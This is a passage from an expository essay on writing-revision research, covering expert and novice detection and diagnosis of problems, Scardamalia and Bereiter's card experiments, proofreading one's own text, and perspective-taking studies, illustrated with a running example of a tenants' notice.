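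The assistant has removed three of the four planted problems (the misspelling, the unclear "it" and the contradiction about the hot water) without identifying any of them. The notice is still partly written for the wrong audience, since it mentions the saving near the beginning and asks for a key at the end. The assistant has also introduced two problems by dropping the Monday deadline and the plain warning that tenants may have no hot water all day. A researcher who counted only the planted problems would score the revision at 75 percent, even though it could leave the engineers unable to enter half the flats.

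A caretaker who diagnoses the wrong reader can proceed differently. The caretaker asks what tenants must know or do, moves sentence 6 to the top and cuts the sentences about costs, quotations and the tank. Sentences 3 and 5 are both relevant to tenants, and with the two close together the caretaker notices that they conflict. A call to the contractor confirms that the water will be off, so sentence 5 goes too:

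*Every tenant must leave a key with the caretaker by Monday evening, because the engineers need to reach a valve in each flat. The work will take place on Tuesday, and the hot water will be off all day.*

The caretaker detected only two of the four planted problems but removed all four. The misspelled "recieve" was in the passage about quotations and the unclear "it" was in the passage about the tank, and the caretaker cut both passages. The caretaker therefore scores 50 percent for detection and 100 percent for removal, a gap like the one between the experts' 58 and 91 percent, without rewording any sentence. So the experts' figures do not prove that they rewrote the letter, because deleting and moving passages to suit a new reader can also remove problems the reviser hasn't noticed.

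The example also helps explain an apparent contradiction. Becker concludes from the experiment that diagnosis is often the most important factor in successful revision, but the experts removed a large share of the problems without detecting them. Both can be true if one diagnosis leads to changes that remove several problems. In the caretaker example, recognising that the text was written for the wrong reader helped more than finding the spelling mistake and the unclear pronoun separately. An experiment that gives one point for each problem will undervalue that recognition.

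Rewriting required the assistant to keep track of the day, the deadline, the key, the caretaker, the valve and the hot water while also deciding on an order and finding the words, and the assistant forgot the deadline. Revising let the caretaker deal with one problem at a time and leave the rest on the page. But unlike the assistant, the caretaker had to know what kind of fault each problem was and how to fix it. Becker places this knowledge in long-term memory, where writers build it up through experience, so a teacher cannot supply it just by recommending that students revise instead of rewriting.

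Rewriting probably also takes less effort for an expert than for a student. *From Novice to Expert* (McCutchen) describes a shift from short-term memory to long-term working memory, which lets a person quickly retrieve what they already know about a familiar kind of task instead of holding it all in mind. For example, a caretaker who has written fifty notices does not have to make a point of remembering the deadline, because they already think of it as part of a notice. This would explain why the experts could replace large parts of the letter safely while the students introduced new faults.

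Some skilled college writers regularly redraft. Each new draft builds on the old one in ways that a sentence-by-sentence comparison does not show, even though the writer seems to start again from nothing. These writers may have diagnosed the old draft without saying so, or may discover what was wrong with it only by writing a better one. Rewriting is therefore not in itself a sign of inexperience, and whether the writer can explain why the text needed it would be a better indication.

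### Objections to the experiment

Protocol studies usually involve few people, and planting many problems does not make up for that. If five experts each read a letter containing 20 problems, the researchers have 100 chances to record a detection but still only five experts. If one expert decides while reading the opening paragraph to write a new handout, that could lower the group's detection rate by more than ten percentage points. Everyone also worked on the same letter, so the experiment cannot show whether the experts would do as well with a technical manual or a short story.

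The researchers may have planted too many problems in the letter for the result to apply to ordinary texts. They need enough faults to compare people's scores, but under the rule of density, experts tend to stop searching and rewrite when a text has many faults. The method would then produce some of the behaviour that the rule describes. A test could vary the number of faults and keep the rest of the letter the same. If density matters, experts should detect a larger share of the problems in the version with fewer faults.

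Thinking aloud may have affected both of the experts' percentages. If the researchers credited only what people said, silent corrections would make the 58 percent too low, and there would be less to explain by precedence and density. Talking may also interfere with writing. Hayes reports that when he and a colleague reduced the verbal working memory available to adult writers, even transcription, physically getting words onto the page, slowed down. Explaining one's thoughts differs from the tasks psychologists use to occupy verbal memory, but if it has a similar effect, it would hinder people composing a new handout more than people moving existing sentences. That could account for some of the students' new problems.

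Whether a planted global problem counts as a problem also depends on how the researchers read the text. Faigley later criticised his own study with Witte for a similar reason. He thought their summary test assigned too much meaning to the text itself, because different readers summarise the same text differently. Everyone would count a spelling mistake as a problem, but whether the coach's letter is too informal for a handout depends on what first-year students expect. The students in the experiment were presumably closer to those readers than the professionals were. A student who left in a joke that the researchers had marked as unsuitable might have missed a problem, or might have judged the joke better than the researchers did.

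Faigley also argued more broadly that expertise can be defined only within a particular community of writers, so there can be no single definition of an expert writer. A journalist who can revise a news story may be a beginner at revising legal contracts. On this view, the professionals did well partly because they worked among people who routinely adapt documents for new readers. A student who missed the same problems might lack familiarity with that kind of work more than a general ability to detect faults.

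He also described the complaint that cognitive researchers reduce culture and power to a variable called "audience". His own example was Lee Iacocca, then head of the car maker Chrysler, who wrote that he gave good news in writing and bad news by word of mouth. Readers could not explain that choice from Iacocca's text without knowing about his position. The manager of the flats may have mentioned the three quotations because the landlord walks through the hall every week and wants to see that the contractor was cheap. A reviser who cuts them helps the tenants but may cause the manager a problem with the landlord.

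The 1987 model can accommodate this information, since revisers consider the situation when they define the task, but it does not explain where the situation comes from or why one reader's wishes count for more than another's. Thomson (2026), in *the process of writing*, similarly criticises Flower and Hayes's general account for leaving out collaboration, writing across languages and the way academic communities reward some kinds of writing and penalise others. She still recommends thinking aloud to academics who want to diagnose how they work. The social objection limits what the letter experiment can establish about experts in general, but people given the same letter and instructions still found different things in it.

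### How later researchers changed the model

During the 1990s, psychologists gave memory and self-monitoring a larger part in the model. By 1996 an updated version separated revisers' knowledge and strategies from their awareness and control of them, and treated working memory as a limit on how well all of these could operate together. A student may know, for example, that notices should begin with the instruction but not think of it while looking for misspellings. In the earlier model this might look like missing knowledge, but in the later one it could mean that the student did not recall the rule at the right time or had no attention to spare. Researchers had by then produced findings on every part of the model but had studied none fully and had barely examined how the parts affect one another.

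Hayes's 1996 model made critical reading central to revision. Becker reports that understanding the content and defining the task were important in the model, as well as spotting faults in the text. So a reviser could fail because they misunderstood the subject. Someone who does not know that replacing a boiler means shutting off the hot water will see nothing odd about sentence 5, however carefully they read.

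Huub van den Bergh and Gert Rijlaarsdam objected that neither Hayes's model nor a rival one by Ronald Kellogg included time. They proposed that activities such as rereading and generating ideas can happen at any point, and tracked when writers did them. In a study of revision, the value of a remark can therefore depend on when it is made, which a detection score does not measure. "This addresses the wrong reader" is useful before the manager has written anything, but acting on it is expensive after the notice has gone to the printer.

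By 2012 Hayes had removed revision from his list of basic writing processes and treated it as a special use of the ordinary ones. In revising, a writer detects a problem in an existing text, plans a solution, puts it into words and writes those words in place of the old ones. Hayes kept the task definition as a "task schema", a stored plan for a job such as revising or summarising, which experience and teaching can change. In this account, rewriting and revising differ less sharply, because anyone who changes a sentence has to produce some new language. The assistant and the caretaker used the same processes on the tenants' notice, and differed mainly in how much of a solution they planned beforehand and how much of the old text they kept.

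Hayes also added transcription and motivation. He and his colleagues had left transcription out because they believed adults did it too automatically for it to affect anything else. One study that changed his mind found that transcription could burden adults who had to write in capital letters as much as ordinary handwriting burdens children. A student who struggles with the physical act of writing may therefore have less attention left for the argument, and may avoid repairs that need a lot of new text.

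The case for motivation came partly from a 1990 study in which students admitted to a college as "basic" writers attended fewer writing training sessions than average and honours students, and spent less of their session time focused on the material. Hayes took this as a sign of lower motivation, though students may also skip training that they find too hard. He expected strongly motivated writers to edit their sentences more. But he acknowledged that his 2012 diagram connects motivation only with the goals a writer sets, and does not show how it might influence evaluation. The diagram therefore cannot explain why a reviser who knows what to look for, and has set out to look for it, gives up partway through the text.

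## Schoolchildren choose diagnoses from cards

In the letter experiment, the researchers had to infer adults' diagnoses from what the adults said and changed. Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter, of the Ontario Institute for Studies in Education, had already tried a more direct method with schoolchildren. In experiments published in 1983, they had children judge a text, explain the judgement and choose a remedy as separate steps, so that the researchers could see which step failed.

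### Compare, diagnose, operate

*Instrucción en el proceso de revisión textual mediante el procedimiento CDO* (Arias-Gundín and García-Sánchez, 2006) describes in detail Scardamalia and Bereiter's three-step model of revision. A writer holds two mental pictures of a text, one of what is on the page and one of what they intended. They first compare the two pictures to find where they differ. Then they diagnose the mismatch by working out what kind it is and what might correct it. Finally, they operate, which means choosing a tactic and producing the new wording. The process interrupts composing, which resumes when the process succeeds or any step fails.

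Suppose a boy writes, "The dog pulled my brother out and he was freezing." He feels that the sentence is not quite what he meant (compare) and realises that "he" could mean the dog (diagnose). He then decides to replace the word and writes "my brother" (operate). If he feels that something is wrong but doesn't diagnose it, he moves on to the next sentence.

Writers can also resolve a mismatch by changing what they intend. The diagram that Guislain reproduces includes this option after the diagnosis. For example, the boy may decide that a freezing dog makes a better story and revise his plan without changing the text.

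The comparison depends on the boy having a clear intention and reading what he actually wrote. Becker writes that Scardamalia and Bereiter thought most writers read their own mental version of a text instead of the words on the page. A boy who reads "my brother" where he wrote "he" won't find a mismatch.

Arias-Gundín and García-Sánchez see the procedure more as a way to make revision easier than as an explanation of how people revise. Guislain points out that Scardamalia and Bereiter kept the model simple to find out where the process breaks down.

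### Taking some of the work off the child

Children might revise little because they cannot judge or repair a text, or because they can but have no attention to spare. Guislain favours the second explanation for young and inexperienced writers, who use most of their limited attention to find ideas and write them down. The writing researcher Ellen Nold argued in 1982 that skilled writers do better partly because they have strategies for reducing these demands on their attention.

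Scardamalia and Bereiter tried to reduce the child's mental work through outside support, a method they called procedural facilitation. They taught children "a simplified executive routine that requires fewer attentional resources", where "executive" refers to deciding what to do next. The routine determined when the child stopped writing and provided lists of possible judgements and remedies. The child still had to write the sentences, judge them and find new words.

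Scardamalia and Bereiter designed the procedure to reveal as much as possible about what children could do, even where a simpler version might have helped them more. Children who revised well with this help must already have had the necessary skills. If they still failed at one step, the failure would be harder to attribute to a lack of attention for managing the process.

### A choice after every sentence

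Ninety children from the fourth, sixth and eighth grades (roughly ages 9 to 14) took part. After writing each sentence, a child chose one of eleven evaluations and explained the choice to a researcher. The child then chose one of six tactics and attempted the revision before writing the next sentence.

Guislain and Becker report these results:

| Step | How the child responded | Result |
|---|---|---|
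| Evaluate the sentence | Chose from eleven evaluations | Mostly appropriate |
| Diagnose the problem | Explained the choice to a researcher | Appropriate, on average, only in the eighth grade |
| Choose a tactic | Chose from six tactics | More effective choices with age |
| Make the change | Rewrote the sentence | Usually no improvement in the writing |

When the younger children reviewed their own sentences with an adult beside them, they could often choose a suitable judgement without giving a suitable reason for it. This is evidence that writers can detect a problem without being able to diagnose it. Becker says more broadly that the children could not explain why they had chosen a particular card. Guislain's account is more informative because it breaks the results down by grade and shows that the younger children had the most difficulty. It compares averages, though, so some fourth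 graders may have explained their choices well and some eighth graders badly.

The children's evaluations could be "mostly appropriate" even if they missed most of the faults. The procedure asked them to decide whether a sentence had a problem. If a child writes ten sentences, two of them faulty, and approves all ten, eight evaluations are right, but the child has detected no faults. To measure detection, a researcher would need to report results for the faulty sentences separately.

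Even good detection may have little effect on the finished text, because each later step can fail. Suppose a child's composition has ten faulty sentences. The child notices eight of the faults, diagnoses four of those, picks a suitable tactic for three and words the change well in two. If the child also spoils two sentences while trying to fix faults they did not understand, the composition is no better than before.

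Becker takes the lack of improvement as a sign that most novices lack diagnostic skill. The younger children's results fit that explanation, but stopping so often may also have made it harder for them to remember what was supposed to come next.

Although their writing usually did not improve, 74 percent of the children thought the procedure made writing easier. They may have liked always knowing what to do next, which is the kind of help procedural facilitation is meant to give. They may also have wanted to please the researcher.

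Scardamalia and Bereiter had a similar result when they used cards to support planning. Students received a cue card whenever they paused while planning and writing essays. Some cards prompted them to expand their ideas, and others to reconsider what they had decided. Becker reports that the students did more reflective thinking, especially when the experimenters gave them the cards, but the quality of their writing did not improve.

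### Green marks and red marks

In another experiment published in 1983, Scardamalia and Bereiter had sixth and twelfth graders mark problems in essays, using green when they knew exactly what the problem was and red when they were unsure. The students then picked from 13 diagnostic cards, with comments such as "Incomplete idea" and "Hard to tell what the main point is". They could apply a card to a sentence, a paragraph or the whole essay. They suggested revisions but did not carry them out, so poor wording could not hide a good diagnosis.

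A student who marks a passage red reports an unexplained unease at the time, whereas Sommers's students described theirs only in later interviews. The mark and the card together separate four cases when the passage really does have a fault:

| | The card fits the fault | The card does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Green mark** | The student probably diagnosed the fault before seeing the cards | The student was confident but mistaken |
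| **Red mark** | The student recognised a diagnosis they had not been able to produce | The student noticed something but could not identify it even with help |

A researcher who counted green marks as diagnoses would credit a student who was confident but wrong. A cautious student might also mark a passage red despite having a good idea of the fault. The colours therefore measure confidence, and the researcher needs the cards or an explanation to check whether that confidence is justified.

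Becker reports that students diagnosed problems better when they were given evaluative comments or suggested tactics for fixing them. She does not break this result down by grade or by type of support, so it is unclear whether sixth graders gained more than twelfth graders, or whether comments helped more than tactics.

It also doesn't show how much the students learned. A sixth grader who can pick out "Incomplete idea" from a set of cards may be just as stuck the next day without them. To find out, researchers would have to take the cards away and give the students a new essay.

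### Recognising a fault and explaining it

In the experiment with sentence-by-sentence stops, children evaluated a sentence by recognising a suitable judgement on a list, but to diagnose the problem they had to recall what was wrong and put it into words for an adult. People usually recognise more than they can recall, so the children might have done better at evaluation even if noticing and diagnosing were equally difficult. A fourth grader who says "it just sounds funny" may know which word is wrong but not how to describe the fault.

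Children can also pick a suitable card by luck. If 3 of the 13 diagnostic cards fit a problem reasonably well, a student choosing at random would pick one of them 23 percent of the time. Luck helps much less when a child has to make up an explanation. Some of the cards also contain part of a diagnosis. A child who chooses a card about confusing the reader has said more than "something is wrong", so what the researchers count as an evaluation may already be partly a diagnosis.

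The results for tactics suggest that the type of answer was not the only reason for the gap. Children also chose tactics from a list, so they only had to recognise the remedy, yet the younger ones chose less effectively than the older ones. Failure to diagnose the problem would explain this, since a child who does not know what is wrong has little basis for choosing between six remedies. Younger children may also know less about what each remedy does to a text.

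In a fairer comparison, some children would choose both evaluations and diagnoses from cards, and others would give both in their own words. If the younger children in each group were still better at evaluating than at diagnosing, the difference between recognition and recall could not explain the gap. If the gap disappeared, the original experiment would mainly show that children find it hard to explain themselves.

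### Stopping after each sentence

A child who checked the tenants' notice one sentence at a time might catch "recieve" and the unclear "it", but would have to remember sentence 3 while reading sentence 5 to notice the contradiction about hot water. The instruction about the key does not appear until sentence 6, the last one, and a child who judges that sentence by itself will probably approve of it.

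To detect the global problem, the child would have to use that last stop to judge the order of all six sentences and consider who would read them. A child could do this, but would by then have made five judgements of single sentences. The children's mostly appropriate evaluations are therefore stronger evidence about local problems than about global ones. A child could make a series of sensible changes to single sentences and still leave a composition badly organised.

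The experiment with coloured marks avoided this limitation because students could apply a card to the whole essay. A student who marked the notice red might choose the card "Hard to tell what the main point is" and suggest moving the key to the top. That card would not help the student notice that the manager had written for the landlord. A set of cards helps only with the faults its designers thought of, and students may settle for the closest description.

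### Practice and the fluent writer

In a later pilot study, Arias-Gundín and García-Sánchez tried teaching the procedure over a longer period, in 25 sessions of fifty minutes each. Eight low-achieving ten-year-olds in the Spanish city of León learned to compare, diagnose and operate, while seven others followed the ordinary curriculum. The eight practised detecting errors, proposing improvements and rewriting texts, working first on spelling, punctuation and grammar and then on content and order.

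The trained children wrote more and revised better overall, with gains in deleting and reordering material. Arias-Gundín and García-Sánchez had expected the main improvement to be in mechanical corrections. They conclude that the teaching improved the texts, though writing more doesn't necessarily mean writing better. With only 15 children, one or two could have affected the result considerably. The children also worked in pairs, which may have helped by giving them a reader.

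López (2021), in *Evaluating effects of different forms of revision instruction*, reports that across primary schools more widely, teaching can make pupils revise more but tends not to improve their texts reliably. Results are better for secondary and undergraduate students. In one successful study that López cites, *The Contribution of Executive Control to the Revising by Students*, Delapaz (1998) gave eighth graders with writing and learning difficulties support in managing the steps of revision. This fits Scardamalia and Bereiter's finding that eighth graders could, on average, explain what was wrong. Help with managing revision is probably more useful to students who can already do the separate steps.

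Age itself may matter less than the practice that comes with it. Guislain suggests that the children in the 1983 experiment may have lacked practice in diagnosing and fixing problems, not the ability to learn. Scardamalia and Bereiter did not expect ordinary writing to provide that practice. They thought someone could grow up to be "a fluent and prolific writer" without developing much skill in either. A person can write a great deal without ever having to say what is wrong with it. Bereiter and Scardamalia's 1987 book, *The Psychology of Written Composition*, has a chapter on these skills called "Fostering Evaluative, Diagnostic, and Remedial Capabilities".

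## Writers look for problems in their own text and in other people's

The children who stopped after every sentence for Scardamalia and Bereiter were judging their own writing. Some faults are harder to notice there than in other people's writing. In a study reported in 1981, the psychologist Elsa Bartlett looked at whether fifth graders noticed sentences that lacked a subject or a predicate, and unclear references, such as a "he" that could mean either of two boys. In other children's texts, they caught about half of the problems that their teachers caught. They found missing subjects and predicates about as well in their own texts, but caught as few as 10 percent of the unclear references that their teachers caught there.

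General carelessness about their own work would not explain that difference. A girl who writes "Tom met Sam and he was crying" knows who was crying, so the sentence seems complete to her, but a classmate can't tell whether "he" is Tom or Sam. Neither of them needs to know the story to see that "Went to the park" has no subject.

Teachers are outside readers too, so measuring children against them misses some faults that authors are best placed to find. A boy who realises that he wrote "Monday" about something that happened on Sunday has found a real fault that no teacher would have marked.

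The disadvantage is sometimes smaller. In *Children's Revision of Textual Flaws*, fifth graders wrote a story for a class anthology and revised both their own errors and errors the researchers inserted in another text. They corrected somewhat fewer of their own, in meaning as well as in spelling and grammar, but the rates were still fairly high. Some of that gap may reflect what the children didn't know rather than a difficulty with seeing their own errors. A child who writes "there" for "their" may not know the difference, and would then miss the same mistake in a stranger's story. A fairer test would give each child's story to a classmate of similar ability and compare what the two children found.

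### Reading what one meant to write

The usual explanation for Bartlett's result is that writers read their own mental version of a text instead of the page, a habit Scardamalia and Bereiter described. Their knowledge then fills gaps that would stop a reader. For example, the manager of the flats asks tenants to leave a key with the caretaker but does not say where to find the caretaker. Because the manager walks past the caretaker's office every morning, they will probably never spot the omission, however often they reread the notice.

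What a writer knows can also shape a whole document. Flower's *Revising Writer-Based Prose* distinguishes reader-based prose, which takes the reader into account, from writer-based prose, in which the writer is "essentially talking to himself". Writer-based prose centres on what the writer did, thought or discovered, and usually either tells the story of the writer's thinking or surveys the information in the order the writer found it. In Flower's example, a teacher writing a recommendation could recount getting to know the student, from the flashy early essays to a terrific last revision. The letter seems well organised to the teacher, who remembers events in that order, but an employer wants to know whether the student is responsible.

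According to Flower, adults write such drafts because it is easier, and on a difficult task this can be an efficient first step if the writer then reorganises the draft around what the reader needs. Writers can't forget what they know, but they can use her distinction to check whether a draft follows the order of their own work.

Writers sometimes understand what their readers want but don't use that knowledge in the text. Flower describes a 1979 study in which Marshall Atlas asked experienced writers and community-college students to answer a worried letter from a group of disabled citizens about a proposed bus system. All the writers had the same briefing, which contained facts that would address the group's worries. Seventy percent of the experienced writers included those facts, compared with 15 percent of the students. Atlas then repeated the experiment with a questionnaire to check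 whether the students understood what the group wanted. Half did not. The other half could answer questions about it but still left the facts out.

So a gap in a letter can have at least two causes, and gap-filling explains neither very well. Some students misunderstood their readers. Others understood them but, in Atlas's view, kept to the standard description of the buses he had given them. Flower suspects that beginners also lack attention to spare, and recommends that they deal with the reader as a separate task.

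### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Familiarity with a text can both help and hinder proofreading. In experiments published in 1993, the psychologists Daneman and Stainton had people spend half an hour writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later, the participants proofread their own essay, a stranger's essay they had not seen before, or a stranger's essay they had studied in an error-free version. The errors included wrong words that resembled the right ones, as in "The best part of student like is socializing."

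People caught fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar ones, as one would expect from Bartlett's work. But they caught more errors in a stranger's essay if they had studied it beforehand, probably because someone who has seen "student life" in the clean version can compare it with "student like". Authors also know the right word, but they may know the sentence so well that they predict it without looking closely at the page.

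Daneman and Stainton repeated the experiment with a gap of two weeks between writing and proofreading. They concluded that authors do badly because they know the text extremely well, and that it probably makes no difference that they wrote it. If so, putting a draft aside should help a writer find wrong words. It may help less with missing information, because people tend to forget their wording sooner than the facts behind it. The manager who rereads the notice after two weeks might spot "recieve" but will still know where the caretaker's office is, and so may not see that the notice leaves it out.

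### Doing the reader's task

If writers overlook gaps because they already know what fills them, they should write more clearly once they have experienced the text as a reader does. Matthew Traxler and Morton Ann Gernsbacher tested this idea in two sets of experiments, published in 1992 and 1993. College students wrote descriptions of solid black geometric figures. Other people read each description and tried to pick the right figure from several similar ones. The researchers judged a description by how many readers chose correctly, rather than by ratings of its style.

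Writers can easily leave something out in this task. A writer who sees a goose in one of these figures may write "It looks like a goose" and think that is enough, though three of the other figures might look like geese too.

In the first 1992 experiment, half the writers learned how well their readers had done, and then all the writers revised their descriptions. Those who got feedback improved their descriptions more. In the second experiment, half the writers received feedback twice on one set of figures, and then all the writers described a new set. Those who had received feedback wrote better descriptions of the new figures too, so they had learned something they could use in new texts.

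Writers were told only how many readers had succeeded, not what had confused the others. They could detect that a description had failed, but they had to diagnose the problem themselves. A writer who learned that few readers had found the goose still had to work out whether the neck, the feet or the whole comparison had confused the others.

Feedback might also have made people try harder. Bonin, Nugier and Méot (2013), in *Impact of a minimal social comparison feedback in written picture naming*, asked students to write down the names of pictures as quickly as possible. Halfway through, some students saw a score that supposedly placed them among the fastest writers or, in a second experiment, among the slowest. Both groups then started writing sooner than students who saw only a message that the next part was loading. Neither score included any information about how to name pictures. Trying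 harder improves speed more easily than clarity, but it could account for some of the improvement in the 1992 experiments.

In later experiments, reported in *Improving Written Communication Through Perspective-taking* (1993), Traxler and Gernsbacher had some writers do the reader's task, matching other people's descriptions to figures, before revising their own. According to Holliway's *Perspective-taking in Young Writer's Descriptive Writing* (2002), these writers consistently produced the most effective descriptions. A writer who has tried to find someone else's "goose" among several goose-like shapes has run into the kind of missing detail they can't see in their own description.

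Holliway adapted the experiment for 78 fifth graders and 76 ninth graders, with 52 other ninth graders as readers. Each child described three figures, revised the descriptions a week later, and described three new figures a week after that. Before revising, every child learned whether the reader had matched the descriptions to the right figures. One group received only this feedback. A second group also read three descriptions by another student and rated how clear they were. A third group matched such descriptions to figures, as the readers had done. Because every group received feedback, its effect on effort cannot easily explain differences between the groups.

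These are the average numbers of figures, out of three, that readers identified correctly, with the two grades combined:

| What the children did before revising | First descriptions | Revised descriptions | New descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received feedback only | 1.95 | 2.28 | 1.93 |
| Received feedback and rated descriptions | 2.04 | 2.20 | 2.34 |
| Received feedback and did the reader's task | 1.67 | 2.20 | 2.38 |

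Only the children who did the reader's task, matching descriptions to figures, improved significantly, and Holliway concludes that the task helped them to meet their readers' needs. But they started well behind and finished almost level with the children who had rated descriptions, so much of their larger gain was catching up. A group that scores low by chance on its first three figures will also tend to do better on the next three, whatever it does in between. The results support the idea that reading other people's descriptions helps, but give less support to the idea that matching them to figures helps more than rating them.

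The children who received only feedback did better when they revised but did worse again when they described new figures. Perhaps they had fixed particular descriptions without learning what readers generally need. One child wrote about looking back at the pictures after reading other children's descriptions: "I can't see the pictures they see." This is close to the problem the exercise was meant to reveal. Holliway's first analyses showed few structural differences between the three groups' descriptions, so it is unclear what the successful writers changed.

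Feedback has had mixed results in other tasks. In *Lifting the curse of knowing* (2021), people judged whether a story character who had no reason to suspect sarcasm would take a voicemail as sarcastic, and feedback on their mistakes improved their judgement. In *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?* (2024), players of a word game chose clues to lead a partner to a target word, and feedback did not make them better at it, although other researchers had found an improvement with an earlier version of the game. The 2024 players took turns giving clues and guessing, whereas the earlier players kept the same role. Playing the other person's role therefore does not always help, and switching may even have given players less chance to work out a strategy for giving clues.

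### Learning from transcripts of readers

A transcript of a reader thinking aloud often shows where that reader got lost, which a count of successful readers cannot show. Karen Schriver, one of the researchers on the letter experiment, had noticed that writers who regularly watched people use documents seemed better at planning text than writers with years of editing experience. She wondered whether watching readers would still help writers later, when they had no reader to watch.

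*What Can Document Designers Learn from Usability Testing?* (Schriver, 1992) describes a classroom test of this idea with 117 third- and fourth-year college students in ten professional writing classes. Five classes, with 43 students, worked through ten lessons built on badly written computer instructions. In each lesson, the students first marked where they thought a beginner would have trouble and wrote a sentence about each difficulty. Then they read a transcript of an actual beginner trying to follow the instructions and used it to find problems they had missed. One manual, for example, told users to edit "text in a human language", and the beginner wondered what other kind of language there could be. The teachers did not discuss the method or comment on the students' answers.

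The other five classes, with 74 students, learned about audiences in more usual ways. They criticised one another's papers, played the roles of readers and received detailed comments from their teachers. Both groups took a test before and after about six weeks of teaching.

For the tests, Schriver used six half-page passages from *Time* and *Newsweek* on scientific and medical subjects such as artificial hearts, holography and babies' smiles, and planted no problems in them. She had 30 first-year students think aloud while reading all six, and counted a place in the text as a problem if at least three of them had trouble there. The students being tested then had to predict where such readers would have trouble, and why. Because the list of problems came from readers' difficulties, it didn't depend on a researcher's opinion of the text, as planted problems do.

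The students who had studied transcripts raised their average score for accurate predictions by 62 percent, from 3.25 to 5.25. The average for the other classes did not change significantly, going from 3.04 to 2.46. Schriver also checked for false alarms and found that the transcript group had improved significantly more than the other classes at telling real problems from harmless passages.

Their gain was in noticing what the passages lacked. Schriver sorted a sample of 400 diagnoses, out of more than 2,800, and used it to estimate how many of each kind the students made per passage:

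| Kind of diagnosis | Transcript classes, before and after | Other classes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 0.84 → 3.76 | 0.65 → 0.96 |
| Something on the page is faulty | 3.84 → 3.61 | 3.19 → 2.24 |
| The problem extends beyond a sentence | 0.98 → 3.76 | 0.92 → 0.99 |
| The problem lies within a sentence | 3.70 → 3.61 | 2.92 → 2.21 |

The first two rows and the last two sort the same diagnoses in different ways. After the lessons, the transcript classes pointed out more than four times as much missing content as before, but no more faulty wording. One student wanted a diagram of an eye in the passage on vitreous humor, the jelly inside the eyeball. The rise in global diagnoses is probably much the same gain counted again, since a missing example or transition usually affects more than one sentence.

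The first test also shows that distance from a text is not enough to make people notice global problems. These students were reading strangers' work, so their own intentions could not interfere, but they made nearly four local diagnoses for every global one. They could find more global problems after reading what confused other people, which fits Hayes and his colleagues' view that considering the audience is a separate reading skill.

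The transcript classes had also practised the task used in the test. In every lesson they marked passages and described a reader's likely difficulty, while the other classes did different exercises. A third group that did the marking without seeing any transcripts would have shown how much the transcripts contributed. However, practice in marking computer instructions does not obviously explain why the gain was almost entirely in detecting missing content, and the test used a different kind of text.

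Schriver tested students' predictions, not their revisions, and used passages written by professional journalists. The study therefore doesn't show whether the same students would have noticed what was missing from their own drafts, where Bartlett's children had the most trouble.

### Faults that only the author can see

Traxler and Gernsbacher held that a writer has to keep track of what they want to say, what they have written and how a reader will interpret it. An outside reader has the text and their own interpretation, but has to guess what the writer wanted to say. Suppose a manager's notice tells tenants that a contractor is coming on "Tuesday", but the booking is for Thursday. The tenants will find the sentence clear. Only someone who knows about the booking can see the mistake, and the manager may miss it by misreading "Tuesday" as "Thursday".

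Readers can also misunderstand a text without noticing. Someone who reads "It looks like a goose" and confidently picks the wrong figure won't report a problem. Traxler and Gernsbacher could tell writers about such failures because they knew which figure was right. If the same reader thought aloud, the transcript might show no sign of trouble, and a writer looking for confusion in it would conclude that the description worked.

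Similarly, readers notice an undefined term because it stops them, but they may not notice that a fact is missing if they had no reason to expect it. If the manager forgets to mention that the lift will also be out of order on Thursday, tenants won't notice the omission until then.

Knowing the intention and knowing the wording need not go together. A person who asks an AI system to draft a letter knows what it should achieve but hasn't chosen its words. An author and an outside reader can combine what they know if the reader reports what they understood from the text and what confused them. A tenant who thinks the notice is fine may say, "So I leave my key by Monday, and there's no hot water on Tuesday." The manager, who has read past the wrong day several times, may notice it when the tenant says it.

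## Eight minutes of instruction in revising the whole text

Experience as a reader helps writers who are looking for global problems. It may do less for a student who thinks revising means correcting sentences, because that student isn't looking for anything larger. Sommers blamed teaching for this narrow view. In the 1987 model of revision, how a reviser defines the task determines what they look for. But we can't tell from drafts alone whether students who define the task narrowly also lack the skill to do more.

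Researchers can try to separate the two explanations by changing only the instructions. In a few minutes, students could learn that revising includes reorganising an argument, but few could learn how to do it. If such a brief lesson improves their revisions, they probably already had much of the skill.

### Two groups revise the same text

Wallace and Hayes (1991), in *Redefining Revision for Freshmen*, gave two groups of first-year students a text to revise. One group first received eight minutes of instruction on how to revise globally, while the other was asked only to make the text better. Their 1990 working paper of the same title reports a total of 38 students. Judges found significantly more global revision in the instructed group's texts and also rated them significantly better.

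In *Research*, a teacher's blog, RayS (2011) quotes the article on how experts and novices begin revising. Expert writers read the entire text to find its major problems and then worked on improving the whole, while novices "began making changes immediately" and searched for local errors. A novice who revises the tenants' notice this way corrects "recieve" in sentence 2 before reaching the request for a key in sentence 6. The novice may then be reluctant to cut sentence 2, which tenants don't need, after putting work into it.

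*Factors Relating to EFL Writers' Discourse Level Revision Skills* (Kobayashi and Rinnert, 2001) calls the effects of the eight minutes of instruction "dramatic". The experiment was so small that a difference had to be fairly large to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. If each group had 19 students and the researchers used the ordinary two-sided test, the instructed group's average had to be about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher than the other group's. The average instructed student would then have outscored about three-quarters of the other group.

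The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size, because small experiments that reach significance tend to overestimate effects. If the true advantage were 0.4 of a standard deviation, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in five, and whenever it did, the measured advantage would be well above 0.4.

Wallace and Hayes also concluded that the instructed students improved generally, not just a few of them. An average alone would not show this, since an average gain of one point among 20 students could mean that every student gained a point or that four gained five points each and the rest gained nothing. If only four had gained, most of the group would have had no unused skill for the lesson to bring out. A general improvement suggests that many ordinary first-year students can revise globally but don't do so when asked to make a text "better".

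The increase in global revision mainly shows that the students followed the instructions. The higher quality is stronger evidence of skill, because a student can reorganise a text as instructed and still make it worse. Sommers's student Rita did much the same with her article.

### Application letters and basic writers

These students all revised someone else's text. In *Better Revision in Eight Minutes?*, Wallace, Hayes and colleagues (1996) tested whether the prompt also worked on students' own drafts. College students in writing courses drafted letters of application to college and then revised them. Students improved their drafts more if the researchers had prompted them to revise globally.

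Suppose an applicant's letter lists her school clubs year by year and mentions only in the last line that she wants to study engineering. If every sentence is correct and she thinks of revision as proofreading, she will find nothing to change. But a reminder to consider the whole letter may lead her to open with engineering and cut the unrelated clubs.

The letters were a harder test than the supplied text in one way, because writers overlook gaps that their own knowledge fills. But they may have been easier in another way, because the students had presumably applied to college recently and had some idea of what the reader wanted. A prompt to think about the reader might help less with a report for engineers, whose needs a first-year student cannot easily guess.

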